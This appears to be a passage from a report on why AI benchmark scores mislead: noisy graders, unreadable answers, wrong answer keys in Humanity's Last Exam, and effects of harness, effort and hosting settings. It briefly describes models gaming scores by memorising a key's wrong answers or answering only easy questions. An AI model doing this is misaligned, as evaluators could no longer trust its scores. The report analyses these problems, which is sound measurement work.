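The nine graders included a deliberately weak one, an old one, and a second copy of one of the others, so the middle column is a better guide for choosing graders today. Even in that column, the number of graders needed ranges from one to five depending on the benchmark, so a single number for all benchmarks would be a guess.

Better instructions helped more than extra graders. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 rubric on MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and its model answers for some subjects, the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3 on the same material. This is encouraging for professional benchmarks, because a rubric an expert writes for one task should be clearer still, though Anand didn't test that kind of rubric.

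Asking which of two answers was better helped even more. One grader was then enough, although this test was small, with 11 systems in the main calculation. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can deal with this by running every comparison in both orders, yet Anand found that only about 16% of the papers audited controlled for order.

Anand compared these errors with published improvements. When one grader marked each answer once, two systems' scores had to differ by between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the 5-point scale, depending on the benchmark, before the difference could be distinguished from measurement error. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. For comparisons by win rate, the median published improvement was 7.0 percentage points, but a benchmark of 500 tasks with one grader could reliably detect only differences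 of about 10 points or more.

Most of the 60 improvements may still have been real. Many came from benchmarks that Anand hadn't measured, and some of those benchmarks may have had better rubrics or more graders. The strongest evidence concerns MT-Bench, where Anand could compare the published improvements with measurements of the same benchmark. All 17 improvements published on it were smaller than it could reliably detect, even with all 80 tasks. Some of those 17 systems may well have been better than their rivals, but their MT-Bench scores were weak evidence of it.

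### When the grader can't read the answer

A grading program has to find the answer in a model's response before it can mark it. Models often write several paragraphs when the program expects a single letter or code, so the evaluation's builders have to decide whether to count answers the program can't read as wrong or leave them out of the score.

Berriche and colleagues found that a model's score can depend heavily on how a benchmark treats answers its grading program cannot read. One test asks models to name the type of programming weakness behind each of 1,000 security flaws. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, both correct. The benchmark's rule ignored unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. If those answers had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%.

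Neither number is a useful measure of what Gemma-4 knows about security. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the instructions and used an AI model to find the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

Other models have had problems similar to Gemma-4's. In another benchmark, which asks models to rate the severity of security flaws, nine of the ten models gave some unreadable answers, and the scoring left those answers out. Counting each one as the worst possible answer lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 percentage points.

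A grading program can also mistake other text for an answer. In one of the benchmarks, a limit on the length of answers made every request to GPT-5.4 fail. The program searched the error messages for letters that looked like multiple-choice answers and scored the model at 0.3%. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Leaving unreadable answers out of the score is usually the worse rule, because a model can then raise its score by giving readable answers only to easy questions. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a buyer whose own software has to read the model's output, but it can badly understate what a model knows, as it did with Gemma-4. Whichever rule a company uses, it should publish the number of unreadable answers next to the score. Without that number, a reader can't tell a model that knows little about security from one that ignored the format instructions.

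### How wrong answers get into the key

The answer key to a hard exam often shouldn't be taken for granted, because filtering out questions that models can answer may raise the share of errors in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them, or 5%. The exam's builders then discard every question on which a current model's answer matches the key. If the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 bad questions also remain, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. The finished exam has about 240 questions, and the key is wrong on about 21% of them.

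Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The organisers offered rewards for finding mistakes. According to the benchmark's own web page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they removed all the errors correctly reported by March 2025.

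Many errors seem to have remained in the answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of independent experts to check the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on how one interpreted the question.

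An answer that contradicts published papers isn't necessarily wrong, since papers contain mistakes too. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. But the exam's organisers then ran their own check and conceded much of the point. The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of about 18% in these subjects. The organisers got 25% when they used a method of counting closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore disagree less about the questions than about how much doubt is enough to reject an answer.

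Even 18% is high. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of the much easier MMLU that found errors in 6.49% of its questions.

### What a wrong key does to the scores

If 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score 80%. It gives the true answer to every question and loses a fifth of the marks for it. More generally, a model's score is

*s* × (1 − *w*) + *m* × *w*

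where *w* is the share of the key that is wrong, *s* is how often the model is right on the sound questions, and *m* is how often it matches the wrong answers.

A model usually matches few of the key's wrong answers, so its *m* is low, but *m* may be high if the model was trained on the key. If the key is wrong on 20% of the questions (*w* = 20%), a model A that gets 70% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong answer scores 56%. Model B gets only 65% of the sound questions right but has learned half of the wrong answers, so it scores 52% plus 10%, or 62%. Model B's score is six points higher than model A's, even though its accuracy on the sound questions is five points lower.

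A model can match the key's mistakes without having seen the key. It might have learned the same outdated fact as the question's writer, or made a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. But when a score is higher than the share of the key that is correct, the model must be matching some of the errors, and someone should find out why.

Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are near the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, the best and worst of the six models that OpenAI compared were only 3.4 points apart, or about seven of the benchmark's 198 questions. A few doubtful answers in the key could account for most of that difference.

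The most detailed evidence on how corrections affect scores comes from *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The researchers reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts, AI models and their own specialists. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

More than 27% of the exam is sound. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, which doesn't affect scores, and some of the uncertain questions may also be fine. The effect on scores gives a better idea of how much of the exam was flawed. Correcting the exam raised most models' overall scores by about 26% as much as it raised their scores on the edited questions alone. This implies that the researchers had changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the questions they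 tested.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about a method for speeding up a language model, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must say how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small differences in how computer chips do the arithmetic. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched the method run on real chips might still prefer the original answer.

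The next table gives scores on the text-only questions before and after the corrections.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

No model overtook another, which fits Hardt's finding that rankings tend to be more stable than scores. But the gaps between models changed. GPT-5.2 was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original exam and five behind on the corrected one.

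That change came from the edited questions. Before the corrections, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on them by 20.0% to 14.4%. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 52.5% to 50.2%. Claude may have picked up some of the faulty answers, since the exam had been public for a year, or it may have been better at guessing what badly worded questions were supposed to mean. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

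The corrected scores may also be too high. The researchers used AI models to help find suspicious questions and propose repairs. This kind of check readily catches a wrong answer in the key that every model disagrees with but can easily miss one that the models share, so it is more likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them. Alibaba also makes one of the models in the table, Qwen3-Max, although that model's gain was no larger than most.

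Correcting exam questions works better in some fields than in others. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually determine the right answer. In engineering and the humanities, about three-quarters of the questions that failed the first check still had uncertain answers. So a corrected version of a broad exam is likely to be more trustworthy in mathematics than in history, though its overall score doesn't reflect that difference.

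There are now several versions of the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked chemistry and biology questions. Artificial Analysis includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index and lists the original among its legacy evaluations. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's result under the original name. Since the Alibaba corrections alone moved scores by 8 to 12 points, anyone comparing two companies' results first needs to find out which version each used.

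### Errors in other benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam may have attracted more scrutiny than most benchmarks, so its problems may not be typical. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a much wider check, in which Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, files and grading rules for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and a minor one in another 15.1%.

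The rate of major problems was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and reached 38.4% in benchmarks of professional work and 41.5% in medicine. This is roughly what one would expect, since a mathematics question may need only a sentence and a number, while a professional task may involve a dozen files, special software and a complicated program to check the result, any of which can go wrong.

Wang and colleagues counted unclear instructions, missing files or software, and faulty checking programs as well as wrong answer keys, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of answer keys are wrong. In one example, the instructions are to look through a project's history with a tool that isn't installed. In science benchmarks, 69% of the flaws were in the instructions.

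The auditor also made mistakes. When experts reviewed 56 of the major problems it reported, they fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly correct. If that 73% held everywhere, the rate of major problems would fall from about 26% to 19%. But the auditor also missed problems. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, it found only 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed, even though it was also given records of models' attempts. The real rate could therefore be higher or lower than 26%. The evidence for professional work is also thinner than for most fields, with only eight benchmarks and 1,160 tasks.

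Faulty tasks affect results. After Wang and colleagues removed them, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models also changed places in the rankings.

### Checking a key before using it

Benchmark builders can catch many of these errors before anyone publishes a score. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose contributors had to write out a full solution to each question. This was meant to make them think carefully, and neither the models nor the graders used the solutions. In several cases, writing one exposed a mistake in the question or led to a different answer. The contributors then read one another's questions and solutions, an AI model looked for errors, and contributors rechecked all of their own questions that no model had solved.

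That last step is sensible but one-sided. A question that no model can solve may well have a wrong answer in the key, but so may a question that several models are marked correct on because they made the same mistake as its author. A builder who re-examines only the failures will mostly make corrections that raise scores. Checking a random sample of the successes would show whether the key also contains errors in the models' favor.

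Builders also shouldn't change the key just because models disagree with it. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the official answer. They checked 998 of them with an automated system that searched for evidence online. It confirmed an error in 238 cases and supported the official answer in 653.

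## Choosing the settings under which the model is run

Two teams can give the same model the same tasks, grade its answers with the same key and still publish different scores, because each team also chooses the wording of the instructions, the effort level, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. On an exam, these choices usually move a score by a few points. On longer tasks, in which the model takes many steps on a computer, they can move it much more and even change which model ranks first.

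### Versions and instructions

Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which tasks the model attempted. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, split evenly between a main set and an easy set. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set. Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two of its older models, o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its computing setup. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%. A report should therefore give the benchmark's version and the number of tasks run, and explain why any are missing.

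The next choice is the wording around each question. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA Diamond. All four use the same 198 questions, but only two include an instruction to think step by step, and only two specify the format of the response's last line. They also differ in temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. One program sets it to 0, two set it to 0.5 and one sets it to 1. Even the two programs that OpenAI wrote differ in both wording and temperature.

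When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with different instructions and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain the whole difference, because six points is only about 12 questions and Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it kept the settings the same. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. So on a simple exam, a reader needn't worry much about the exact wording of the instructions.

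Prompt wording matters more when the model has to produce a finished document. In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work rigorously, turn its files into images to inspect the layout, and avoid unusual characters. GPT-5 then looked at its own files in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

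Any customer could copy those instructions, so using them isn't cheating. But OpenAI wrote them after studying GPT-5's particular mistakes, and they might help a rival model less if it makes different mistakes. A company that compares its model with others should publish the full instructions and say whether it put as much work into the instructions for the rival models.

### Effort levels

More effort usually raises a model's score, but the size of the gain varies widely. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 7.0 points higher at the highest effort level than at the lowest. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models at three effort levels on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Between the lowest level and the highest, scores changed by anywhere from −4.1 to +19.3 points. Here are the results for four of the leading models, averaged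 over five harnesses.

| Model | Lowest effort tested | Middle | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score of all 19 models at the highest setting, but at the lowest it scores about ten points below the other three. A buyer who saw only the right-hand column and then ran the model at low effort to save money would probably have chosen the wrong model.

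One company's "high" setting may also involve far more thinking than another's, and Koc and colleagues warn against reading their three levels as equal amounts of computation. The effect of more effort also depends on the task. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, accuracy rose smoothly with effort on mathematics and science questions. On programming tasks with many steps, the model always wrote more at higher effort, but its accuracy sometimes stalled or dipped.

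OpenAI's practice of publishing the highest score from any effort level also tends to overstate a model's performance through chance. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort levels and chance typically moves each measured score by 2 points. The best of the five will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's true score. This difference is small, but it matters because many of the gaps between leading models are small too. A company can avoid the problem by choosing the effort level in advance or publishing the score at every level.

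The effort level should also be one that customers can use. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI for a time listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.5% rather than 5.5% on its version of a cybersecurity test, and later explained that the higher figure came from an effort level that wasn't on sale.

### Number of attempts

Averaging several attempts at each task makes a score steadier without changing what it measures. Epoch AI says evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times for this reason. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds measures something else, and the resulting score is always at least as high as the average.

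On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. If every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance of passing, the last two figures would be about 95% and 24%. The actual figures are much closer together because the model reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, so extra attempts help less than they would if all tasks were equally hard for it.

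Which figure matters more depends on whether the work will be checked. A programmer with a good set of tests can let a model try three times and keep whichever program passes, so the 75.1% is relevant to them. The 48.8% is more relevant to someone who wants to automate bill payments without checking them.

A developer can also have an AI model choose among the attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues tried this on GDPval by generating four versions of each piece of work and having GPT-5 pick one. Customers can do the same, but they must pay for all four versions and the judging. Developers should report such a score with the number of attempts, the method of choosing and the total cost.

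### Tools and harness

For agent tasks, in which the model acts through software, the harness is often the setting that matters most. It determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still see, what information it gets when a command fails, and when the run ends. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, a six-point difference was indistinguishable from chance.

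Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Finding the Right Fit*. They tested a newer model, Kimi K3, in two harnesses on a task that involved moving a text box in an image. Both times, Kimi sent the image editor GIMP a script with no command to quit, so GIMP kept running. The harness called Pi has no default time limit on commands, so Kimi got no response, and the run ended after 40 minutes with a score of zero. The other harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout. Kimi then identified its mistake, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. Li, Zhou and colleagues admit that the successful run was partly lucky, but Kimi made the same mistake in both runs and was able to recover only in the harness that stopped the command.

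They also measured the effect on professional work, using 99 tasks from a version of Agents' Last Exam. The scores below include partial credit.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
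| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.2 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 | – |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 6 to 16 points. Kimi came last in OpenHands and second in openJiuwen. A company's own harness wasn't always the best for its model. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex, and DeepSeek's model got its lowest score in DeepSeek's harness.

Some of these differences are probably noise, because Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only one run per task. Kimi, for example, scored seven points higher with openJiuwen than with Pi, doing better on 25 tasks, worse on 13 and the same on 61. Tossing a coin 38 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The 16-point gap between Kimi's best and worst harnesses is less likely to be due to chance.

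In a broad evaluation, the harness can also change which fields a model seems good at. On JobBench's main set, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 in the Codex harness, 34.6 in OpenCode and 33.1 in OpenClaw. But in architecture and engineering, it scored lowest in Codex, with 35.9 against 41.6 and 40.0 in the other two. The occupation groups average only about nine tasks each, so this reversal may be partly chance. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, also found that the effect of switching between Claude Code and Codex depended on both the model and the scientific field.

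### Does the model matter more than the harness?

Across a wide range of models, scores depend more on the model than on the harness. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, found that on Agents' Last Exam, scores varied by 18 points between models within one harness, while a given model's score varied by only 5 or 6 points between harnesses. On ShellBench, the typical range was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 points between harnesses.

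Release announcements mostly compare leading models. Among ShellBench's five highest-scoring models, the range was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top five by score was bound to shrink the first range, but release announcements involve the same kind of selection. If an announcement doesn't name the harness, the harness could easily account for the whole gap between models.

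The strongest evidence that harnesses matter little comes from programming. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Because the total variance includes the differences between easy and hard tasks, even a small share can affect scores. If models solve between 20% and 80% of the tasks, 0.3% means that a harness's average score typically lies two or three percentage points from the mean across harnesses. An effect of that size matters when one model leads another by three points, but not when it leads by 20.

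Harnesses can produce similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In the same test, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in another harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. A report should name the harness and its version, list any changes to its default tools, and give the number of tokens used per task.

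### Limits on time and length

Every evaluation limits how long a model can work. JobBench allows an hour per task, while Li, Zhou and colleagues allowed two hours for most of the professional tasks in their test. Evaluations may also limit the number of steps, the length of an answer or the money spent. Researchers sometimes tighten these limits to save money. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of programming agents, cut one benchmark's limit from 1,000 steps to 300, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores under the original limit.

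Raising a limit helps only if that limit was stopping the model. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in software, tried time limits of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes with three models on the same 40 tasks. The differences in results weren't statistically significant, though with so few tasks the researchers could have missed a modest effect. A limit that is much too low can ruin a result, as it did for GPT-5.4 in the cybersecurity audit.

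The most useful figure to publish is the share of attempts that hit each limit. A time limit hardly matters if 2% of attempts ran out of time, but if 40% did, the score partly measures speed.

### The service that hosts the model

Developers can usually run their own models directly. Outsiders have to send requests to a hosting service, and dozens of services may offer the same downloadable model. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different services, and every model's score varied between them. Some services rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others cut answers short. The requested effort level never reached one service, so gpt-oss scored the same there at low, medium and high effort.

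In this test, Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing when it publishes scores. The results therefore show what can happen when an evaluator doesn't check for failures. Problems were worse for newer models, the ones independent evaluators are in a hurry to test.

The way a program calls a model can affect the model's score even when the service works properly. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

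Hosting failures can also look like a weakness of the model or the harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues recorded 62 runs of Kimi K3 in the Pi harness on a set of difficult programming tasks. Errors from the hosting service cut 25 of the runs short, and the researchers scored those as failures. They blame the harness for not recovering, which is reasonable when evaluating the whole system, but Kimi's 11% score in that harness should not be taken as a measure of how well it programs. Evaluators should report the service and interface they used, the dates of the runs, how many requests failed, and how they scored the affected runs.

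### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. It is an unusually clear example of how much a harness can affect scores, though it isn't a broad evaluation.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

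| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort level changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the other. An evaluator who had used only the Standard harness would have concluded that the model needs a lot of effort to play these games, when it mainly needs access to its earlier thinking.

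OpenAI had already found the same problem with the previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. The official score of 7.8% doesn't come from the public games, so it isn't the right baseline for this comparison.

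Both of GPT-6 Astra's best scores are correct. The 62.7% shows how the model compares with others when all of them have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down, while the 99.9% measures how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. OpenAI gave only the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its announcement, without naming the harness. A reader who compared that figure with a rival's Standard score would be comparing memory features as well as models.

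ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement, but the 99.9% score seems to be better evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the model's customers get the same memory features, which aren't specific to puzzles.

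The foundation also ran the model in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs. The foundation says that those results measure the model and its tools together and are not comparable with the human tests, since the human players had no such tools.

Even a careful evaluator's stated settings may not match a particular run. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on these games to $10,000, but ARC Prize lists a cost of more than $17,000 for every score in the table.

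### A common harness or the best one for each model

The case for a common harness is that it keeps differences in software from being mistaken for differences between models. Everyone can see the rules, and a small company isn't penalised for having less money to spend on tuning. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and warns that customising the harness for each model risks fitting it to the test.

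Even when two models are run in the same harness, the choice of harness can determine which one scores higher. On the difficult programming tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points when both models ran in OpenHands, but lost by 30 points when both ran in Pi.

The case for testing a model in the best harness is that customers use models in products like Codex and Claude Code, and a score from a harness that handicaps the model can badly understate what it can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Anyone assessing whether a model could do something dangerous also needs its score in the best harness.

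But nobody can be sure they have found the best harness, and a developer is likely to search harder for one that suits its own model. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer app so that it could use a new feature for creating files. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and some extra software. This was a sensible attempt to be fair to Claude, but it makes the result a comparison of products, and an outsider can't easily recreate a consumer app as it was on a particular day.

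Searching for the best harness can also produce a score that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Noqta, a technology site, reports that in ARC Prize's own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness tuned to particular public games. It quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" while allowing general settings available to every customer. Evaluators can also guard against this problem by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) did.

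An evaluator with enough money can test models in more than one harness. WildClawBench, a set of 60 agent tasks, has one leaderboard for models in a shared harness and another for the same model in different harnesses. Running the leading models in several shared harnesses is better still, because it shows whether a lead depends on the harness. In the professional tasks that Li, Zhou and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by between 0.7 and 8.2 points in all four shared harnesses, and by 2.0 points when each model used its own company's harness. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra did better on those tasks, but a company could have truthfully advertised a lead of less than one point or more than eight, depending on which harness it chose.

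## Combining many fields into one score and stating its uncertainty

To combine hundreds of results from fields that may have little in common into one score, an evaluator has to decide how much each field counts. That decision alone can change which model comes first. The evaluator should also say how much of the result could be luck, since a different set of tasks would have produced a different score.

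### How much each field counts

The simplest method is to divide the number of tasks a model passed by the number it attempted. Every task then counts equally, so a field with 60 tasks has three times the influence of a field with 20, even if it has more tasks only because they were cheap to write. An evaluator can instead score each field separately and average the results, so that every field counts equally, or weight the fields by something like their share of total wages. In the invented example below, the two models swap ranks twice across these three methods.

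| | Tasks | Share of wages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 60 | 25% | 80% | 70% |
| Law | 20 | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Nursing | 20 | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Average with every task equal | | | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Average with every field equal | | | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Average weighted by wages | | | 62.5% | 61.3% |

Each of these averages can be valid, depending on what the score is for. Weighting fields equally suits a buyer who wants a model that handles many kinds of work, while weighting them by wages suits an economist estimating how much paid work AI could affect. Weighting tasks equally makes sense only if the number of tasks in each field reflects how much that field should count. GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations, but its public set has five tasks for each one, so a plain average gives the best-paid occupation no more weight than any other.

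The weight given to each field can also change which real model ranks first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's combined index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A combined index that gave software enough weight would have put Fable first.

Evaluators who use pairwise comparisons can treat each one as a match between two models and calculate a rating, much as chess federations do. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of their matches equal to

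1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On a test of building interactive 3D scenes, Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271. If the ratings use the usual scale, this 47-point lead means graders should prefer Astra's work about 57% of the time. Ratings can rank models that have not been compared directly. But, like win rates, they only measure models relative to each other, and fields with more comparisons have more influence unless the evaluator corrects for this.

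Artificial Analysis has to combine ratings with percentages in its Intelligence Index. The index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and divides those shares among nine evaluations. If every question counted equally, AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, would make up 58% of the index. Under the actual weights, one of the 40 physics problems in CritPt counts 25 times as much as one question in HLE-Diamond.

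An evaluation's influence on the index depends on how its result is scaled as well as on its official weight. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, has a weight of 15%, and its result is a rating. To put the rating on the same scale as the other scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm had divided by 1,000, the same lead would have added 1.5 points at the same weight.

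### GDPx and its two rankings

GDPx gives its 11 fields equal weight, however many of the 206 tasks each contains. Each model attempts every task three times, and Kan and colleagues average the results. At launch in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) updated the ranking on November 26. GPT-6.2 Astra then led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth, still with 10.9%, and Gemini 4 Neon was sixth with 10.1%.

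AI companies use safety filters, which automatically stop a model from answering requests that might help someone do harm. On GDPx, these filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The blocked tasks still count towards the model's score, which lowers it.

Counting blocked tasks as failures can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model passes 24% of the tasks in each of eight fields, but its filters block everything in the other three, so its average over all 11 is 17.5%. A rival with no filters that passes 18% in every field will rank higher, although it did worse in all eight fields where both models answered. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Kan and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Neon is the best model in biology, and think the likely reason is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often.

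They therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields, and say that a case can be made for either ranking. The argument for keeping all 11 fields is that a blocked model is less useful to someone like a biologist who needs an answer. The argument for leaving out the three is that a benchmark of intelligence shouldn't penalise a model for declining a task on safety grounds. OpenAI's model comes first in both rankings.

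The shorter list is hard to interpret because by late November it also graded law and finance differently from the main list. At the launch, Kan and colleagues had found that nearly every model scored zero in those two fields, where a task normally earns full marks or nothing. The November 26 version of the shorter list gives partial credit in both fields. They make up a quarter of that list, so they could now affect the ranking a great deal, after barely affecting it before. If a model's rank differs between the two lists, a reader can't tell whether the filters or the partial credit explain it.

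Publishing both lists is still better than choosing one. Publishing the number of blocked attempts for each model would help even more, particularly for comparisons over time. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra but itself refuses some tasks that the older model's filters blocked. Part of GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score might therefore come from changes in what the model refuses or what its filters block.

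Filters matter less when a benchmark contains few sensitive tasks. Artificial Analysis says blocked questions may lower models' scores on its evaluations, but not materially.

### Counting nearly the same test twice

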